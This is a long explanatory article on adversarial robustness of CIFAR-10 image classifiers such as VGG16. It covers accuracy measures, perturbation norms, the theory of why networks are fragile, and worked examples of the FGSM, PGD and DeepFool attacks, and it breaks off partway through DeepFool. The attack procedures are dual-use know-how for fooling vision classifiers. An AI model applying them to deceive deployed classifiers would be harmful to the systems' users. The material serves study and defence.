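# Adversarial Robustness of VGG16 and Other CIFAR-10 Image Classifiers, and What Accuracy Does Not Show

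## The network, the images and the attacker

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Many of the most successful classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through successive layers of small filters learned from labelled examples. These networks are very accurate on standard test collections, but an attacker can usually get a wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving the right label despite such changes.

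A classifier can be highly accurate on unaltered images and have no robustness to attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by robustness, and the last entry in one of its tables is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 network with standard training and no defence. It labels 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (a limit researchers write as 8/255).

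### CIFAR-10

Both percentages refer to CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that Alex Krizhevsky put together with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each photograph belongs to exactly one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Of the photographs, 50,000 are for training and the other 10,000, with 1,000 from each class, are for testing.

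The photographs are thumbnails, 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so to a network a picture is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. (They come from a much larger web collection, Tiny Images, whose retraction over sensitive content the UCI dataset archive mentions. CIFAR-10 itself remains in use.)

Classifying CIFAR-10 images is easy by current standards. Krizhevsky's early convolutional network reached 89% accuracy on the test images at its best, while the highest accuracy on unaltered images in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) is 99.5%.

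### VGG16

VGG16 is older than most of the networks on the leaderboard. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested how depth affects accuracy by adding layers while holding the rest of the design fixed. VGG16 is named after their research group at Oxford, the Visual Geometry Group, and the network's 16 layers with learned weights. The first thirteen are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to some local pattern. The last three are fully connected, so every unit takes input from every output of the previous layer.

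All the filters are 3×3. Three such layers in a row cover a 7×7 patch of their input and need 27C² weights for C channels, while a single layer of 7×7 filters would need 49C². Five pooling steps each halve the width and height by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The number of channels grows from 64 to 512 over the course of the network.

The original VGG16 classified 224×224-pixel images into 1,000 classes and had 138 million weights. About 103 million of those are in the first fully connected layer, which connects a 7×7 grid of 512 channels to 4,096 units. Nearly all of these are unnecessary on CIFAR-10, because halving the width and height five times reduces a 32×32 image to a 1×1 grid. The version in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) keeps the 13 convolutional layers but has only two small fully connected layers, for a total of about 15 million weights. It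 also adds batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. Its clean accuracy is 93.25%.

Other versions differ in detail. The network in *Reconstructing Pruned Filters using Cheap Spatial Transformations* (2021) ends in a single classification layer. The one in *Deep Model Compression based on the Training History* (2021) has 14,982,474 weights and reaches 93.96% accuracy. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) started from weights learned on ImageNet photos, enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to fit, trained for ten more rounds and got 89%. "VGG16 on CIFAR-10" therefore refers to several networks, and a robustness figure for one may not hold for another.

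Researchers still test VGG16, a 2014 design, partly because it is small and simple. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of methods for making networks robust, uses VGG16 for all its experiments because the network is well known and small enough for the available computing resources. *Evaluation of Convolutional Neural Network For Image Classification* (2026) attributes VGG16's frequent use as a reference model to its straightforward architecture.

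People also still build on VGG16. *Multi-Class Brain Tumor Classification Using Advanced Deep Learning Models* (2026) reuses its convolutional layers unchanged to extract features from brain images, and *Towards Investigating Residual Hearing Loss* (2026) uses them as the first half of a network for scans of the inner ear. Attack researchers often make adversarial examples on a VGG network and then try them on another model. Hsain and colleagues did this with VGG16, and *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) did it with VGG19. None of the 99 entries in the RobustBench table that ends with the WideResNet is a VGG network, so the evidence on VGG16 comes from separate papers, each with its own set-up.

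### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Write f(x) for the label that the network f gives to image x, and y for the right label. For n test images,

clean accuracy = (number of images with f(x) = y) / n.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy is an average over 10,000 test photographs, so the WideResNet's 94.78% means 9,478 right and 522 wrong. It also serves as an estimate of how the network will do on new pictures of the same kind, but that estimate is less reliable than it looks. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set as close to the original as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% across a broad range of networks, even though nobody had attacked the images. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reported a drop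 of 3% to 15%. Chance in the draw of 10,000 images would normally move a score near 95% by less than half a point either way.

Robust accuracy asks for much more. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, define it as the fraction of images that the network labels correctly under every change in some permitted set. Usually the set contains all changes δ (a list of 3,072 small numbers, one for each colour value) whose size ‖δ‖ is at most a budget ε:

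robust accuracy = (number of images with f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n.

Robust accuracy is still an average over images, but an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every permitted change δ.

The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, since δ = 0 is within any budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It can be much lower, though. Suppose that in a set of cat and dog photographs, the red value of the top left pixel was 127 in every cat picture and 131 in every dog picture. A classifier that answered "dog" whenever this value exceeded 129 would have a clean accuracy of 100%. Changing that value by three would fool it on every picture, so its robust accuracy at 8/255 would be 0%, yet no person would notice the difference. Real networks are not this crude, but the example shows that a clean accuracy of 95%, or even 100%,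 does not guarantee any minimum robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy is measured on only one of the many pictures within the attacker's limit around each test image. At a limit of 8/255, each of the image's 3,072 values can take 17 levels, from 8 steps down to 8 steps up (fewer near the ends of the scale). That allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, different pictures.

Nobody can check every allowed perturbation of an image, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. An attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. This is a serious caveat for most networks, but it hardly matters for the WideResNet, whose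 measured robust accuracy is already 0.0%.

### Norms and budgets

A budget requires a way to measure the size of a change. Most work on CIFAR-10 uses one of two measures, called norms. The ℓ∞ norm (pronounced "ell-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared differences.

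Networks usually work with colour values rescaled to between 0 and 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. Some leaderboard entries use exactly 0.031, which is slightly less. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5.

| Change to one CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Within 8/255 in ℓ∞? | Within 0.5 in ℓ2? |
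|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8 steps | 0.031 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| All 3,072 values by 2.3 steps | 0.009 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 254 values by 8 steps | 0.031 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| One value by half the full scale | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | yes |

Neither budget contains the other, as the first and last rows show. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change in one conspicuous pixel, which the ℓ∞ limit rules out. Bunzel nonetheless treats 0.5 in ℓ2 as the weaker threat overall. Robust accuracies at the two budgets measure different things and are not directly comparable.

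The 8/255 limit is a convention with a loose justification. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A change of 8/255 is much larger than the changes this argument covers. Croce and colleagues instead justify the limit on the grounds that the thresholds used in the literature are small enough that the true label should stay the same. For example, a picture of a truck still plainly shows a truck when every value is off by 8 steps. The change may still be visible, however, and Hsain and colleagues call 8/255 "slightly perceptible".

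Croce and colleagues also describe robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A network that fails at 8/255 has a defect, but one that passes may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or alters its colours, since neither budget was designed for those changes.

### Types of attacker

Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the network's input but not the network itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture, weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally but can often submit images and see its predictions. Gray-box attackers fall between the two and might know the architecture but not the weights.

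Full knowledge is a strong assumption, as NIST admits, and is made mainly to test a system against the worst case. It is more plausible for VGG16 than it may seem, because Simonyan and Zisserman published their trained weights. If someone builds a medical classifier on VGG16's convolutional layers and leaves them frozen, any attacker can download that part of the system.

Attackers also have different goals. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong label, such as "ship" for a picture of a dog. An untargeted attack succeeds with any of the nine wrong labels possible on CIFAR-10, so it is never harder than a targeted one. Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as a failure, so it measures robustness to untargeted attacks. By definition, it depends on whether any δ within the budget causes a wrong label, and the attacker's knowledge affects only the chance of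 finding one.

### The first adversarial examples

The idea is older than deep learning. NIST traces early evasion attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to two papers from 2004 on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one under Biggio and one under Szegedy, independently found that an attacker could use a model's own gradients to search for such inputs. (A gradient tells which way to nudge each input value in order to raise the model's error.)

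Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that deep image classifiers have them. They chose an image and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 length, that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. Today this would be called a targeted white-box attack. It worked on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. They got AlexNet to label a row of assorted photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0–1 scale, or less than 2 on the 0–255 scale.

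Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the classifications correct. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large made every classification wrong. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size, which helps explain why nobody had found the problem by testing with noisy pictures.

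A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step along the gradient. On CIFAR-10 this made a convolutional network mislabel 87.15% of the test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong answers. Their budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed images on a different scale, so it can't be compared directly with today's 8/255. They compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on natural images but fail on inputs unlikely to occur naturally. They argued that the networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear.

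## Theory: why an accurate network can be fragile

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument on a linear classifier, which is far simpler than VGG16. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products, and uses the sign of the total to choose between two labels. The total is w·x, where w is the vector of weights and x is the image. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the total becomes w·x + w·δ.

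To raise the total as far as possible under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one, always by the full ε. Every value then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and nothing cancels out. For n values and an average weight size of m,

largest shift = ε × m × n.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. If the weights have size m = 0.01 and the budget is ε = 8/255, the largest shift is ε × m × n, or about 0.96. If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.017. Both changes have the same size in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the worst-case change moves the total √3072 ≈ 55 times as far as the random one. This is why random noise did little damage in the early experiments. The ratio grows with resolution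 and is about 388 for the 224×224 colour images that the original VGG16 classified.

The argument is exact for linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adversarial changes to each pixel of up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. They also tried to protect a deeper network by training it on images with random noise of the same size, but it still mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise.

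The argument is less certain for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that common designs are deliberately close to linear because that makes them easier to train. VGG16, for example, uses units called ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but its effective weights change at every border between regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them, in the direction chosen by the one-step attack FGSM, crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation. They do rule out strict linearity around an image. But the explanation only requires small contributions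 to add up, and they may still do so even if the effective weights change many times along the path.

A more serious gap is that the size of the shift does not by itself show that a classifier is fragile. The totals for ordinary images must also lie closer to zero than an attacker can push them. If two classes differed strongly at every pixel, their totals would grow with n as well, and a shift of 0.96 might not change any predictions. Fragility therefore depends on how strongly each input value differs between the classes, compared with ε.

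### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made up a two-class problem in which each value differs very little. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input consists of:

- one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p (say 0.95) and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number

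If d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054, a single weak feature has the right sign only 52% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time, well above the accuracy of the reliable feature.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or about 0.11. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, which gives the weak features the same distribution as those of the other class. A classifier that averages them drops from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.11 can't flip its sign.

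Tsipras and colleagues proved that no clever design avoids this. Suppose that p is at least 0.5 but less than 1, and that the attacker's ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η. Then any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − e has

robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

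The 19% follows from simple arithmetic. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so even if all its errors fall in this group, it follows the weak features in at least four fifths of the group. Reversing the weak features of an input from the other 95% makes it statistically identical to an unaltered input of the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, but they now point to the wrong class, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95% right, which is 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, every feature now points to the wrong class.

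A classifier that used only the reliable feature would have 95% accuracy with or without the attack, but ordinary training does not find this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues showed that for slightly larger η, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers produces one with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training against the attacker gives both a clean and a robust accuracy of p.

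Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off arises because they chose a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. More data would not help, because the same limit holds even when the distribution is fully known. The theorem applies to photographs only if they also contain many weak signals that are useful together and easy to reverse.

### Useful but fragile signals in CIFAR-10

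In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such signals in CIFAR-10. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the right label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget. They call features that are useful but not robust "non-robust features".

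Their best-known experiment used deliberately wrong labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a class at random, and made an adversarial example that the network assigned to that class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label. A photograph that still plainly showed a dog might now have the label "ship".
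4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on the original, unaltered test images with their true labels.

The labels in this training set look random to a person, so a network that learned only what people can see in the images should get about 10% of the test images right. The network trained on this set reached 63.3%, while the same kind of network trained on the normal data reached 95.3%. The faint adversarial changes must therefore have carried information about real ships and dogs.

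In another version, the new label was always the next class on the list, so every altered dog had the label "frog". A network that used the visible content would predict the training labels perfectly, but it would label test dogs as frogs and score about 0% on the test set. The trained network scored 43.7%.

These results support the explanation in the Tsipras model. Ordinary training encourages a network to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person could notice it. An attacker who reverses such features changes information that normally helps the network classify images correctly.

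Critics have raised several objections to the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Gabriel Goh estimated that a little of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from robust features, because the adversarial changes may slightly alter those too. This can't explain the version that reached 43.7%, where robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images, so some adversarial examples are simply faults of a network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable.

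Prach and Lampert (2024) also argue, in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, that the definition of a feature is too loose to reveal much about the data, because it covers every possible function of an image. They used something more concrete, the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are 3,072 perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. When they discarded the first 512, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the last 1,024 directions, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it reached about 39%. A robust classifier can't use differences that small, because an attacker can overwrite them.

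The directions with the most variance were much less informative. The first 16 account for about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them classified only 43% of test images correctly, despite fitting at least 99% of the training images. This result is stronger evidence than the relabelling experiment that CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial problem, because it does not depend on any network's adversarial examples.

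### A limit for every classifier

Fragility may be unavoidable for any classifier, whatever features it uses. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a result of this kind by assuming that a smooth generator produces each image from d random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution. Smooth means that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest case, moving the list of numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t, where L is a constant.

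The proof uses a geometric fact about normal distributions in any number of dimensions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a region holds at least half of the probability, then nearly all of the rest lies within a short distance of it. Now suppose that no class holds more than half. For an image of any class, the other classes together make up at least half, so a list of numbers with a different label is usually close by. The share of images whose label a change of length L × t can alter is at least

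1 − √(π/2) × e^(−t²/2).

For t = 2, this is 83%. A change of length 2L is small compared with the image if d is large. If L = 1 and the images are as long as the lists of numbers, typically about √d, the change is 20% of the image's length for d = 100, but only 2% for d = 10,000.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so it would apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes do not fool people, no smooth generator with very large d can produce the distribution of natural images. The theorem is valid, but photographs may not meet its assumption that images come from such a generator.

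They also calculated the limit for CIFAR-10, using an image generator with d = 100. For any classifier, a quarter of the images must have a label-changing perturbation no longer than 10% of the typical image length. A picture with all its values at half the scale has a length of about 28, and 10% of that is 2.8, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For a VGG network with 5.5% error, a perturbation of 0.023% was enough to change the label for a quarter of the images, making the network more than 400 times as fragile as the theorem requires.

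Much of the difference comes from images that the generator would never produce. When the altered image also had to come from the generator, the VGG network's figure rose to 0.48%. Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least half of this robustness could, in principle, be carried over to arbitrary changes by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can make and classifying that instead. For the VGG network, this would be roughly a tenfold improvement. Its fragility therefore comes mostly from the network itself rather than from the limit.

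### The distance between the classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that image data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It reports that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or 54 steps on the 0–255 scale. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220. An attacker with the usual budget of 8 steps therefore cannot get even halfway from one of these images to one of a different class.

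They then proved that such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and label each input with the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog by less than r, the result is still less than r from a dog picture and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from any possible image of another class. The classifier is therefore right on every image, for every change smaller than r. With the measured CIFAR-10 distances, r would be about 27 steps, more than three times the usual budget.

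The two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem have no such gap. Their weak features follow normal distributions, which extend over all values and therefore overlap, and the reliable feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in today's networks comes from the training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

The theorem holds, but the measured distances are weak evidence that it applies to CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any of their 3,072 values, so unrelated pictures are almost always far apart. In the artificial problem with 3,072 weak features, even the closest pair from different classes among 50,000 examples would differ by more than 3 in some feature, while the attacker can change each feature by only 0.11. The examples would pass the separation test, even though no classifier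 can be both accurate and robust on that problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern a finite set of images and do not imply perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

Human vision is a better reason to think that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert argue that people label such pictures accurately and are not affected by small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features. If so, a robust classifier might have to give up the last few points of clean accuracy. That loss is much smaller than the gap between 95% and 0% robust accuracy, and it does not explain why ordinary networks fail completely.

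### The data that robustness needs

Even if a robust classifier exists, 50,000 training images may be too few to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes of points in d dimensions, centred on opposite points θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and each coordinate of a data point also has random noise of up to a small constant times d^(1/4). Although the noise can be much larger than the signal, a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier uses the example as its weights (with the signs reversed if the label is −1), and the noise averages out over many coordinates.

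That classifier is fragile for the reason given in the linear argument. Leaving constants aside, weights copied from one example each have size d^(1/4), so an attacker can shift the total by about ε × d^(1/4) × d. The total for an unaltered point is about d, so the attack works once ε exceeds roughly d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attack fails once n reaches about ε²√d.

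Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples suffice and that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. For a fixed budget, the extra data needed grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the square root is about 55. This does not give the number of images needed, because the theorem leaves its constants open and assumes the data form two round clouds of points, which photographs do not.

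The number of extra training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In another artificial problem, where every value is −1 or +1, a classifier that first rounds each value to −1 or +1 needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy. This may be why researchers made quick progress on handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white.

Prach and Lampert constructed a much harder case. Every coordinate except the last is randomly −1 or +1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from these values. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign also reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it as easily as the red value in the cat and dog example. A robust classifier therefore needs the rule, and learning an arbitrary rule requires seeing nearly every combination of the other coordinates' values.

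With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, 23 dimensions are enough to keep any learner's average robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. The 22 large coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and the learner can only guess on the rest. No photograph collection has labels as arbitrary as this, so the result shows what is possible but can't be used to estimate robust accuracy on real images.

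CIFAR-10 does show the milder effects that a shortage of data would cause. Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network on adversarial examples until it fitted the training set even under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images, while its clean accuracy was about 87%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap for three training methods. Prach and Lampert found that networks with provable guarantees can also fit the training images robustly, so the networks are large enough for the data they have. Each doubling of the training set raised the guaranteed accuracy on test images by about 5 points.

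Non-robust features and a lack of data are compatible explanations for fragility. Ilyas and colleagues note that a robust learner has to discard non-robust features, so it learns less from each image and needs more images.

### Explanations from inside the network

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are fragile because they represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one slightly activates others. On normal inputs, few features are active and the interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, each in the direction that disturbs the target, and the disturbances add up as the pixel changes do in the linear argument.

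Gorton and Lewis tested this in small artificial networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. They varied how often each feature was active, which changes how much superposition a network learns. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped markedly where the features settled into opposite pairs. Training against attacks reduced superposition. In the two networks they compared in detail, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary one as in the robust one.

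The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the network ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. The more robust versions were easier to break down into separate features with a standard tool, which suggests less superposition. But nobody can yet measure superposition directly in such a network, or change it without changing anything else. So robust training seems to reduce superposition, but the experiment can't show that superposition makes real classifiers fragile.

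This account also suggests another explanation for the relabelling experiment. The adversarial changes might carry information about ships because they activate interfering combinations of parts that the network uses to recognise ships. Fragility would then come partly from how the network packs its features. Prach and Lampert's results would still hold, since they concern the images themselves.

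In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) attributes part of this fragility to the fully connected final layer, which VGG16 also has. This layer scores each class by a weighted sum of features. Wang replaced it in a ResNet-34 with a rule that picks the class with the nearest average feature vector. Neither version had adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 the altered network kept high accuracy under a very small ℓ∞ attack that made the usual version's accuracy collapse. Wang also found that the new rule is worse at telling similar classes apart. The comparison used a single gradient-based attack, so the altered network's true robustness may be lower.

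### From theorems to one trained network

None of these results gives the robust accuracy of a particular VGG16. Tsipras and colleagues' formula requires values of p and η, which nobody knows how to define for photographs. The limit from Fawzi and colleagues is an upper bound far above what real networks achieve. Yang and colleagues proved that a good classifier exists under certain conditions, but this doesn't help in judging an already trained one. The results on data concern what a learner can achieve on average over a family of problems.

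Clean accuracy and architecture do not determine robustness either. Ilyas and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways. In two of these, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a given network used. They made each new image by adjusting an unrelated picture until it produced the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the original image.

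| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on normal images | 95.25% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on normal images | 90.83% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 21.85% |

The adversarially trained network is more accurate on clean images and far more robust than either network trained on rebuilt images. Those two networks differ by about two points in clean accuracy, but only one has any measured robustness.

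The weights of a two-class linear classifier are enough to calculate exactly how fragile it is. An image is safe if the classifier labels it correctly with a total further from zero than ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change allowed to any input value, m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of weights. VGG16 has no comparable formula, so measuring the fragility of a given copy requires attacking it.

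## Attacks with full access to an ordinary network

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate how its output would respond to a small change in each input value. The four standard white-box attacks all use this calculation. FGSM and PGD set a maximum size for the change and look for the one within that limit that raises the network's error the most. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

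### One full-size step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 in 2014. It relies on the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right label, so it is 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and 2.3 at 0.1.

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each of the image's 3,072 values, and the entry tells how fast the loss rises as that value increases. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give all the entries. FGSM then computes

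x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇L).

For a small change δ, the loss rises by about ∇L·δ. This is the linear classifier's w·δ with the gradient in place of the weights, so the best change under an ℓ∞ budget has the same form. For VGG16 this is only an approximation, because the gradient can change over the step.

Take four colour values from an image, an invented gradient and a budget of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale:

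| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 | 3 |
| Gradient | +0.40 | −0.03 | +0.002 | −0.11 |
| After FGSM | 128 | 56 | 208 | 0 |

Value 3 moves as far as value 1, although its gradient is 200 times smaller. Value 4 would fall to −5, so the attack sets it to 0, the lowest valid value.

### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and calculates a new gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. (The name says "descent" because the attack descends on the negative of the loss.) One run goes as follows:

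1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every value of the image.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by the step size α, in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection,

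x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α × sign(∇L(x_t)) ).

Two steps of size 2 on the same four values might look like this:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 | 3 |
| Random start | 127 | 61 | 195 | 5 |
| Gradient signs at the start | + | − | + | − |
| After the first step | 128 | 59 | 197 | 3 |
| New gradient signs | + | + | + | − |
| After the second step | 128 | 61 | 199 | 1 |

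In the first step, value 1 would reach 129, but the projection returns it to 128, which is 8 above the original. The gradient for value 2 then changes sign, so the second step moves it back up. FGSM pushed value 2 down to 56 because it used only the gradient at the original image.

The random start lets an attacker run PGD several times on one image and explore different parts of the permitted set. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of five test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained against attacks. Based on this, they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with a much higher loss. They acknowledged that the experiment can't rule out rare points where the loss is far higher.

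For their hardest test on CIFAR-10, they used 20 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses the same settings, and Hsain and colleagues used 10 steps of size 2 when they made adversarial images on VGG16 to test on other models. With steps of size 2, a pixel value needs four steps to move from the original to the edge of the budget and eight to cross the whole permitted range, so 20 steps leave room to change direction. If the number of steps times the step size is less than the budget, the attack can't reach all of the permitted set from the original image.

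### The nearest boundary: DeepFool

FGSM and PGD show only whether they fooled the network within the chosen ε. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates how far an image is from the nearest wrong label.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the answer is a formula. The label changes where the total f(x) = w·x + b equals zero, and the shortest way there in the ℓ2 norm is at right angles to that boundary:

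δ = −f(x) × w / ‖w‖², with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

A classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 has ‖w‖ ≈ 0.55, so an image to which it assigns a total of 0.1 is about 0.18 from the boundary.

A CIFAR-10 network has ten class scores and so nine boundaries around each image, none of them flat. DeepFool treats them as flat at the current point. For each wrong class k, it divides the gap between the scores of class k and the original class by the length of the difference between their gradients:

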